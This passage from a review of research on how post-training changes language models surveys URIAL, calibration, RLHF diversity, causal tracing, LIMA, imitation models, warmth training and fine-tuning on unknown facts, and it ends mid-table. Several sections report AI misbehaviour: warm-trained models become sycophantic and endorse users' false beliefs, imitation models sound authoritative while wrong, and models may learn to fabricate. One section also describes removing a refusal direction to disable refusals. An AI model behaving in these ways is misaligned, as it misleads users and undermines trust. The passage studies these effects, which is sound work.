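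| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 (4.50) | 4.44 (4.29) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 (3.78) | 4.74 (4.65) | 4.67 (4.54) |

The URIAL prompt closed about 90% of the gap for Llama-2-7b, and the other two base models did better with it than their post-trained versions did. But the grades may reflect style as well as accuracy. Llama-2-7b scored 4.16 for factuality with URIAL, but only 3.56 with a prompt that had plainly written examples and no description of the assistant. Perhaps the polished examples helped the model recall more, or perhaps GPT-4 gave higher marks to well-organised answers, which were also more than twice as long. Human raters agreed with the GPT-based comparisons 87.8% of the time, but people can also mistake good style for accuracy.

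Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and agentic tasks may still need post-training, so they don't recommend URIAL for everything.

Lin and colleagues also found a case in which post-training seems to have made an answer less accurate. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral-7b with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the post-trained Mistral-7b-Instruct answered that Facebook had not changed its name. They suspect that the model overfitted its SFT data and forgot earlier knowledge. They cite an earlier experiment in which SFT on one set of instructions cut a Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 42.5 to 30.3. Neither result proves that training removed the facts from the model's weights.

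### Exam scores and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of professional and school exams. The two versions did equally well on average, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining. GPT-4 is much larger than the models Lin and colleagues studied. Style could not affect the grading because the exams have an answer key.

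Although the averages were equal, GPT-4 did better on some exams after RLHF and worse on others, with a drop of about nine percentage points in advanced school calculus. Multiple-choice questions also make knowledge easy to access, because the correct answer is among the options. OpenAI says post-training improved the model on the company's measures of factuality, so equal exam averages don't mean that both versions would give users the same number of false statements.

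OpenAI found that post-training made the model's calibration worse on a subset of MMLU. The pretrained model's confidence in an answer closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly weaker after post-training. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so outsiders can only guess at the reason, but one possible explanation follows from the RLHF objective.

Suppose that on a certain kind of question the base model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, and that A is in fact correct 70% of the time. Pretraining favours exactly these probabilities. A reward for correct answers favours choosing A every time, which earns 0.7 points on average, while choosing A on 70% of occasions earns only 0.58. If training cannot tell the questions apart, and $\beta$ is 0.25 as in the earlier examples, the optimal model gives A a probability of

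$$\frac{0.7\,e^{0.7/0.25}}{0.7\,e^{0.7/0.25} + 0.3\,e^{0.3/0.25}} \approx 0.92$$

After post-training, the model's first choice is still A, so its exam score stays the same. But it is now 92% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Post-training could therefore damage calibration without adding or removing any facts.

### Less varied answers

Pushing probability towards favoured answers should also make a model repeat itself. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this by comparing an RLHF model with the SFT model it started from, which isolates the effect of RLHF. They trained versions of LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

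Three scores measured how varied each model's summaries of the same post were. The first counted distinct word sequences, and the second compared the summaries' meanings using numerical representations of the text. On both, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's. The third counted how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another, and the models did not meaningfully differ on it.

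The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. To find out why, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. On the word-sequence and meaning measures, the selected summaries varied from post to post at least as much as ordinary SFT output. The reward model alone therefore can't explain the loss of variety, and the reinforcement learning must have contributed. Raters' preference for familiar text may also play a part.

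In the experiment, a stronger penalty for departing from the SFT model further reduced the variety of outputs for a given post, although in theory it should have restored some of that variety. Performance also fell.

The RLHF model's summaries were less varied, but GPT-4, used as a judge, rated them better, including those of news articles, which the RLHF model had not been trained on. Kirk and colleagues also applied their measures of variety to models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences. They suspect that the measures suit short texts, and RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

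*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens from how varied its answers are overall. Both can be called "diversity," but SFT and reward-based training affected them differently in a controlled series of models. A claim that post-training reduces diversity is therefore incomplete without the kind of diversity and the training stage. The experiments by OpenAI and by Kirk and colleagues predate the rise of RLVR, so they provide little evidence about how rewards for correct answers affect calibration or variety.

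### Locating facts inside the network

Comparing outputs cannot show whether post-training has erased a fact or the model still holds it but no longer states it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the models' internals in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They mainly studied three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, an SFT model and the developer's finished assistant, called Instruct.

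Language models process text through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Du and colleagues used a technique called causal tracing to find the hidden states that matter when a model judges a fact. They wrote pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and prompted the model with four worked examples so that it would label each statement TRUE or FALSE. The procedure has three steps:

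1. Run the model on the true statement and save every hidden state.
2. Run it on the false statement and save those hidden states too.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the true statement, and record

$$M = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If the replacement makes the model label the false statement TRUE, that hidden state carried information about the fact. Repeating the replacement for every layer and token, and averaging the results over many pairs of statements, shows where this information affects the model's answer.

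Post-training barely changed the maps. In both the base and the Instruct version of Llama, the important hidden states were at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlation between the two maps was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements, which covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and other simple facts. The maps were almost identical even for one set that Du and colleagues built from facts in the SFT data.

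The correlations make the maps look slightly more alike than they are, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them. The maps therefore match wherever both had low values. Individual points still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show only where information about a fact has an effect, not what the information is. If post-training had taught the model the wrong country for a city, the model might process the error in the same place.

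A further test by Du and colleagues partly compared content. They inserted hidden states from the base model into the post-trained model, and vice versa. Base-model states almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained states often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and also develops new ones. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis's account of storage better than it fits the idea that post-training adds only style.

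### Directions for truth and refusal

Du and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They averaged the hidden states for each group at a chosen layer and took the difference:

$$\mathbf{t} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the hidden state at the last token of a prompt containing statement $s$, and $D_{\text{true}}$ and $D_{\text{false}}$ are the sets of true and false statements. The result, $\mathbf{t}$, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a hidden state lies along $\mathbf{t}$, the more likely it is that the model is processing a true statement.

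The base and post-trained models had very similar truth directions. On the Llama Instruct model, a classifier based on the base model's direction was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than one based on Instruct's own direction. Adding the base model's direction to Instruct's hidden states made Instruct call false statements true about as effectively as adding its own direction did, and subtracting the base model's direction had the reverse effect.

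This suggests that an assistant that states a falsehood may still represent it internally as false. However, the test was easy, with simple statements and a prompt that asked for a label of TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues read the hidden state just before the label, so the direction may partly reflect the word the model was about to output.

For refusal, Du and colleagues computed a direction in each model by taking the difference between its hidden states for 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. Post-training changed this direction. The Llama Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states lowered the rate to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made the Instruct model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8% of them. The base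 model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so some refusal existed before post-training, but post-training changed how the network produces it.

Refusal changes what a model states, but may not change the knowledge it stores or its ability to access that knowledge. This makes it different from both a change in tone and the addition of a new fact.

Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with base models. They examined one likely cause, a change in entropy neurons. These units in the last layers make a model more or less confident by scaling its scores for all tokens without changing their order, so altering them could worsen calibration without reducing accuracy. But the base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the cause of the change in confidence is still unknown.

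### Which layers change most

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) examined how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model layer by layer. They chose the OLMo2 family, in sizes from 1 to 32 billion weights, and Mistral-7B because both are available in a version that has had SFT but no preference training.

In the largest model, structural similarity before and after post-training stayed above 0.98 (where 1 means identical) for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last. Post-training moved the average hidden state by less than 1 unit through most of the network and by more than 12 at the end. Some of that jump may only reflect scale, since hidden states also grow much larger in the last layers. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models and found that the weights near the output changed most. It makes sense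 for a new style to show up there, because those layers turn the network's processing into a choice of token.

The layers that change most don't necessarily matter most, though. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and used small adapters to train one or more blocks at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 7B model scored 37.5% when they trained a single inner block and 28% when they trained every layer. Training only the block nearest the output is evidently a poor way to improve at math, since it gave the 1B model a score of 13.5%, compared with 19% for training every layer.

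Zhao and colleagues also exchanged blocks between the base and SFT models. MMLU scores fell slightly when they exchanged blocks at either end and rose slightly when they exchanged middle blocks. In the example they give, the differences were between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to support a strong conclusion. They suggest that the last layers overwrite old information while the middle layers combine old and new. This is compatible with their measurements, but they did not follow any particular fact through training.

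### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by simply restyling tokens, without changing how it processes the relationships between them. To isolate it, they froze all of a base model's internal layers and retrained only the output layer, the matrix that converts the last hidden state into a score for each possible token.

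If $f_b(x_t)$ is the base model's last hidden state for the text $x_t$, and $W_b$ is its output matrix, the modified model's scores are

$$(W_b + \Delta W_b)\, f_b(x_t)$$

Training adjusts $\Delta W_b$ so that the probabilities match the chat model's on the same text as closely as possible. Chen and colleagues did this for two sizes of Llama-2 and tested how much of the chat model's improvement the new output layer could reproduce.

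| Test | Size | Base model | New output layer | Chat model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (correct) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| AdvBench (harmful answers) | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and AdvBench contains harmful requests. The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety but only part of that in mathematics.

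A word problem about pastries shows both the benefit and the limit of the new output layer. The base model added up the prices per dozen without multiplying them by the number of dozens. With the new output layer, it worked through the items one at a time, as the chat model did, and this better layout helped it get each subtotal right. But it then added the subtotals of 204, 160 and 330 incorrectly and got 894, while the chat model got the correct total of 694.

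URIAL compares less well with the chat model on the same tests than it did in GPT-4's grades. Chen and colleagues found that the URIAL prompt raised Llama-2-7b's TruthfulQA score from 34% to only 41%, while the chat model scored 68%. Lin and colleagues had reported similar factuality grades for the two, 4.16 with URIAL and 4.26 for the chat model. So a prompt may make a base model's general answers seem almost as factual to a judge as its chat version's, but still leave a large gap on questions designed to catch false beliefs.

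Drawing the line between superficial and deep changes at the output layer is debatable. The layer's matrix has about 131 million entries in the 7B model, so a change to it could be a very long program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense. The layer also acts on a hidden state that summarises everything the network has computed, which may include unused signs of the correct answer like those Gekhman and colleagues detected. A new output layer could use these signs, for example by favouring "not" whenever the hidden state indicates that the sentence is about to become false. Chen and colleagues' test would classify this change as superficial, although it would reverse the meaning of the model's answer.

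The test detects whether a simple adjustment at the end of the network is enough to produce a change, not whether the change is one of style. On TruthfulQA, adjusting the output layer alone achieved most of the improvement, even though changing an answer from false to true is not a change of style in any ordinary sense. If post-training taught a model to be courteous by changing its middle layers, the test could classify some of that courtesy as deep.

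Because the internal layers stayed the same, the base model must already have computed much of what it needed for the better answers. The results therefore suggest that post-training improved how the model retrieves and states knowledge more than it added to what the model stores. They don't rule out some new knowledge, though. $\Delta W_b$ was trained on the chat model's probabilities for questions from the same collections as the tests, so it could have picked up a few answers directly.

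### Tracing a change to its cause

Comparing two finished models also can't show which part of the training caused a difference. Mistral-7b-Instruct's mistake about Facebook could have come from an outdated example answer, from a general habit of answering with a short, confident "No", or from the forgetting that Lin and colleagues suspect. The two models' answers would look the same in each case.

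An intermediate version of a model can help show which training stage caused a change only if the later version was trained from it. Du and colleagues' SFT version of Llama comes from the Tülu 3 project, while the Instruct version is Meta's own. Both started from the same base model, but neither was trained from the other, so a difference between them may not come from preference training. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by starting RLHF from the same SFT model they used for comparison.

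Even then, one stage of training changes many things at once. A set of example answers has a tone and a typical length, covers certain subjects and contains certain facts, and the model learns from all of these together. To separate their effects, researchers have to train several copies of the same model on datasets that differ in only one respect.

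## Experiments that fine-tune on tone and format

Researchers can fairly easily change the style of a set of example answers. They can pick answers that share a style, copy the output of an existing assistant, or have a model rewrite each answer in a new tone without changing its claims. They can then train a model on those examples and check whether anything besides its style has changed. Some early experiments relied mainly on people's opinions of the answers, which turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy.

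### A thousand chosen examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, the largest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote most of the rest themselves. They wanted questions on many subjects but answers in a single style, so they excluded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question.

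Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. LIMA won or tied 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It also tended to beat a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. The Alpaca comparison is the most informative about post-training, because the commercial assistants differed from LIMA in their base models as well as their fine-tuning.

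More examples of the same sort did not help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's grades for the helpfulness of its answers stayed flat. The variety and quality of the examples mattered more. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of replies that the researchers graded excellent from 45% to 76% in a test of ten longer dialogues.

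The crowd workers in these tests judged which answer was better overall. The tests had no answer key, and nobody systematically checked the facts. In one conversation in the paper, LIMA's output refers to Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then includes a story in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before him. A reader could enjoy the story and miss the mistake. The raters agreed with one another about 80% of the time, but this could reflect a shared liking for tidy, confident answers.

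LIMA's knowledge must have come almost entirely from pretraining, because 1,000 fine-tuning examples can contain very few facts. This part of the superficial alignment hypothesis follows from the experiment's design. The comparison could not show how accurate LIMA was, or whether heavier post-training would have made it more accurate.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used both ratings and factual tests to study imitation models, which are open models fine-tuned on a commercial assistant's answers. Many people at the time believed that such models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The researchers trained several base models on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and from other collections of its answers.

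The ratings seemed to confirm the optimism. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But the models did no better than their base models on any of the benchmarks that Gudibande and colleagues ran, which covered factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the scores fell:

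| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The drop in the second row may reflect the scoring rather than lost facts, because the test counts an answer only if it matches the expected wording exactly, and a model that has learned to chat may put the right name inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. It is more telling that more imitation data did not raise the scores, while a larger base model did.

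The third row shows that narrow imitation can work. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on them closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger. Some of the answers may have supplied facts that the test needed. The models also learned to reply in a few words, which helps with exact-match scoring, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from knowledge.

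The crowd workers missed the weakness because the imitation models had copied the features people usually use to recognise a good answer. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 99% after training on 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in that comparison. In one example about machine learning, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

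Spotting those errors would have taken a specialist or a lot of time. Gudibande and colleagues had already removed coding questions because crowd workers could not review them reliably, but answers to many of the remaining questions probably needed checking too. Lack of expertise may not fully explain the missed errors, though, because GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', even though it presumably had the knowledge to catch more of them.

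### Correct format, wrong answer

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran a stricter version of the LIMA test in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K's math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers, using the same instructions that Zhou and colleagues had given their judges. It preferred the LIMA copy's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the math copy's on 0.24%.

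These figures imply that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the problems. The math solutions follow a terse template of sub-questions and calculations, which may have made them less appealing than a friendly explanation. On questions that require combining two facts, however, GPT-4o preferred the task-trained copy 57% to 20%, in line with that copy's higher accuracy.

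Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, for mathematics, coding, following instructions and two-step factual questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 8, a model that scored 30% after 100 examples would score 40% after 1,000 and 53% after 10,000. The rule can only be approximate, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and most base models get something right with no examples. Within the range tested, though, accuracy showed no sign of levelling off after a few hundred examples.

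To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. The models were supposed to break each problem into sub-questions, answer them in turn and mark the final answer with a delimiter. Failures to follow this format fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set, which held 7,500 examples for mathematics. The paper also reports a near-perfect correlation between reasoning mistakes and total mistakes. This is weaker evidence than the point at which each kind of mistake stopped falling, because the correlation covers only four amounts of training and formatting mistakes also correlate strongly with the total.

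Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis can hold even if scores do not level off quickly, because higher scores can require far more information. One of their controls supports this defence. They applied the same adaptation methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, and its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. The training examples could teach almost no mathematics to a network that had not been pretrained.

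However, this defence keeps only the weaker claim that fine-tuning builds on abilities from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had also said that a rather small set of examples should be enough, citing their flat helpfulness grades. Raghavendra and colleagues show that a small set is enough for format but not for accuracy in mathematics. Their experiment can't show whether thousands of worked solutions taught the models new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable.

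### Dividing a budget between examples and comparisons

If a model needs only a few examples to learn format, a developer might spend the rest of the budget on something else. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference data. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights more than 1,000 times, on summarising, general helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. They used budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and relied mainly on DPO for preference training.

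With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was better to give a larger share to preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. This comparison assumes that SFT and preference examples cost the same. For the mathematics data, generated with GPT-4o, an SFT example cost about twice as much as a preference example (0.23 cents against 0.11), which gave preference data a further advantage.

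Skipping SFT entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics, where applying DPO directly to a base model produced only modest gains, even with 10,000 pairs of answers. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the answers. The base model often gave a number or a short phrase with no working, even when prompted to proceed step by step. DPO alone encouraged some working but did not teach the required format. A little SFT taught the format, and DPO could then improve on it.

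This agrees with the theory, since DPO discourages large departures from the reference model, and a base model that almost never writes out its working would have to change a lot. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty on large departures, helped slightly. SFT solves the problem by first replacing the reference model with one that already writes in steps.

The result is also a reason to doubt that format is "superficial". A model that writes out its working can use each intermediate result in the next step, so the format affects whether the final answer is right. A friendly greeting doesn't give the model any intermediate results to use. To test whether tone alone can change accuracy, researchers need examples that differ in tone and little else.

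### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher came close to that design in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. According to the instructions printed in the version first released in 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o was to keep all factual details unchanged and the length about the same, while expressing empathy, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

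The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. All five had already been through ordinary post-training as assistants, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a new tone afterwards. Tests on a separate set of prompts confirmed that the tone had changed. The warmth score uses GPT-2, an older model, to compare how probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

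To measure accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The error rate rose on every test:

| Test | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
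| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

On plain questions, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after controlling for the model and the test. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The 7.4-point increase is still large, since the original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%.

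Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, and anger and happiness made no significant difference. In other versions, the user proposed a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion.

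This is sycophancy, and here it arose from SFT on a few thousand answers rewritten to be warm, without any feedback from raters. The rewrites were meant to contain no new facts, but training on them changed which facts the models told users. The result also gives the clearest test of whether a model can access a fact it does not state, because the same model answered the same question with and without the user's suggestion. If it gives the right answer when asked plainly and the wrong one when the user proposes it, it can access the fact.

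The extra mistakes on plain questions are harder to interpret, because the warm models may have become worse at recalling facts or more likely to guess. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals, including "I don't know" responses, from the results of every test except disinformation. If an original model responded "I don't know" and the warm version guessed wrong, the error rate would rise even though neither model could recall the answer.

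### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers checked for general damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. General damage therefore seems unlikely in the larger models. However, MMLU is multiple-choice, so it could miss a decline in unaided recall. Asking the same questions with and without answer choices would have been more informative.

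Length doesn't explain much of the effect of warmth training either. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

For the most persuasive check, Ibrahim and colleagues took the same conversations, had the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral instead of warm, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. In every condition, the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of cases. Both sets of models were fine-tuned on the same subject matter, so neither that nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference.

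Warm and cold replies may still differ in more than warmth. A direct reply states the answer first and plainly, and learning to do this might itself improve accuracy. The instructions for the warm rewrites also included reassurance and validation, which are close to agreement. They limited validation to feelings, not beliefs, but a model trained on the rewrites may not have learned that distinction.

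Asking for warmth in the prompt instead of training for it had a weaker and less consistent effect. But when the user held a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b. The models evidently associated warmth with agreement to some degree before the experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this association could come from human conversation, where people soften the truth to be kind, or from earlier preference training.

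### Separating warmth from error

Later research has looked at whether that association can be broken. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary warmth training made models less safe. Conditioning the training on a less agreeable persona improved safety, and the models still wrote more warmly than before fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to warmth lies at a small angle to the one for compliance, so moving the model along the first also moves it along the second. But both kinds of fine-tuning made the two directions less alike, so the angle may be only part of the explanation.

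The same paper found modest declines on MMLU in all its models and calls them consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues. The findings match only loosely, because only the smallest of Ibrahim and colleagues' five models scored lower on MMLU, and warmth training did not make any of the five noticeably less likely to refuse harmful requests. Neither result replicates the central finding about open-ended factual questions.

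*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) makes a more direct challenge. It accepts that constant warmth may lead a model to soften corrections and validate false beliefs, but says the useful question is when warmth suits the task. It compares Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt, which asks for warmth everywhere, with prompts that ask for different amounts of warmth or fit the tone to the context. It also trains new measures of empathy and checks them against people's preferences, arguing that existing measures often rely on shallow signs of warmth. This matters for the earlier result because a score based on whether a reply sounds like a friend talking could favour a model that simply agrees with everything.

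Ibrahim and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model can be made warmer without becoming less accurate. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If a model trained that way sounded just as warm and made no extra mistakes, the problem would be what usually accompanies warm language in the training data, and developers could fix it by choosing different examples.

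## Experiments that fine-tune on new facts

Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone of their examples and tried to keep the facts fixed. Other researchers fine-tuned on questions and answers that all looked alike, and varied only whether the model could already answer the questions. They were testing an idea from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

### Schulman's argument

Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. The Decoder reported one of his examples, a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model has already stored this fact, the example teaches it to say what it has stored. If it hasn't, the model may learn to produce a plausible title whenever someone asks about a film, even though the training answer is true.

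Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on a fact it lacks may simply memorise that one question and answer, which does little harm and little good. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. People who write training examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

The opposite mismatch can teach a model to withhold something it knows. For example, a developer might train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, including an "I don't know" to a question that the small model could have answered. Schulman thought that SFT could supply examples of admitting doubt, but that a model would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so.

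Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, the model could learn the film's title, as it would have in pretraining. The other was that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, the SFT model made things up less often than the RLHF model, though another reader pointed out that this held only for the largest size. Settling the question required testing what a model could answer before fine-tuning it.

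### Sorting facts by what the model can already answer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions based on the database Wikidata. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. From each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers in all, and sorted the questions into four categories:

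| Category | Share of questions | Most probable answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | Right with every prompt | Not used |
| Maybe known | 23% | Right with some prompts | Not used |
| Weakly known | 17% | Never right | Right at least once |
| Unknown | 36% | Never right | Never right |

These categories measure whether a model can give the right answer when asked. Some "unknown" facts may still be in the weights, since *Inside-Out* later found signs of such hidden knowledge in other models. But fine-tuning on other facts seldom helped models recall them. In the earlier paper's category-by-category tests, no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

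The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 examples each and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They kept every subject and answer in the test set out of the training sets, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. About a third of the test questions were unknown to the model, so it could not get a perfect score.

### Slow to learn and costly once learned

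When the model already knew half the facts in the training set, it soon reproduced most of the known answers but took much longer to learn the unknown ones. In most runs, test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned only a small fraction of the unknown examples. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the rest. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

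A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the unknown examples were harmful in themselves or only displaced known ones. They deleted the unknown examples and trained on the rest. When they stopped training at peak accuracy, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model trained without the unknown examples did better, and its lead grew with the number deleted. Early stopping therefore avoids most of the damage, but it does so by ending training before the model has learned the new facts.

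A simple formula captured most of the variation across training sets and stages of training:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to reproduce. Learning the unknown half of a mixed set should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, the same drop as in the example above. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were missing from the training set, though the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

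The researchers also trained on one category of fact at a time:

| Training facts | All test questions: at the peak | After 50 passes | Highly known test questions: at the peak | After 50 passes |
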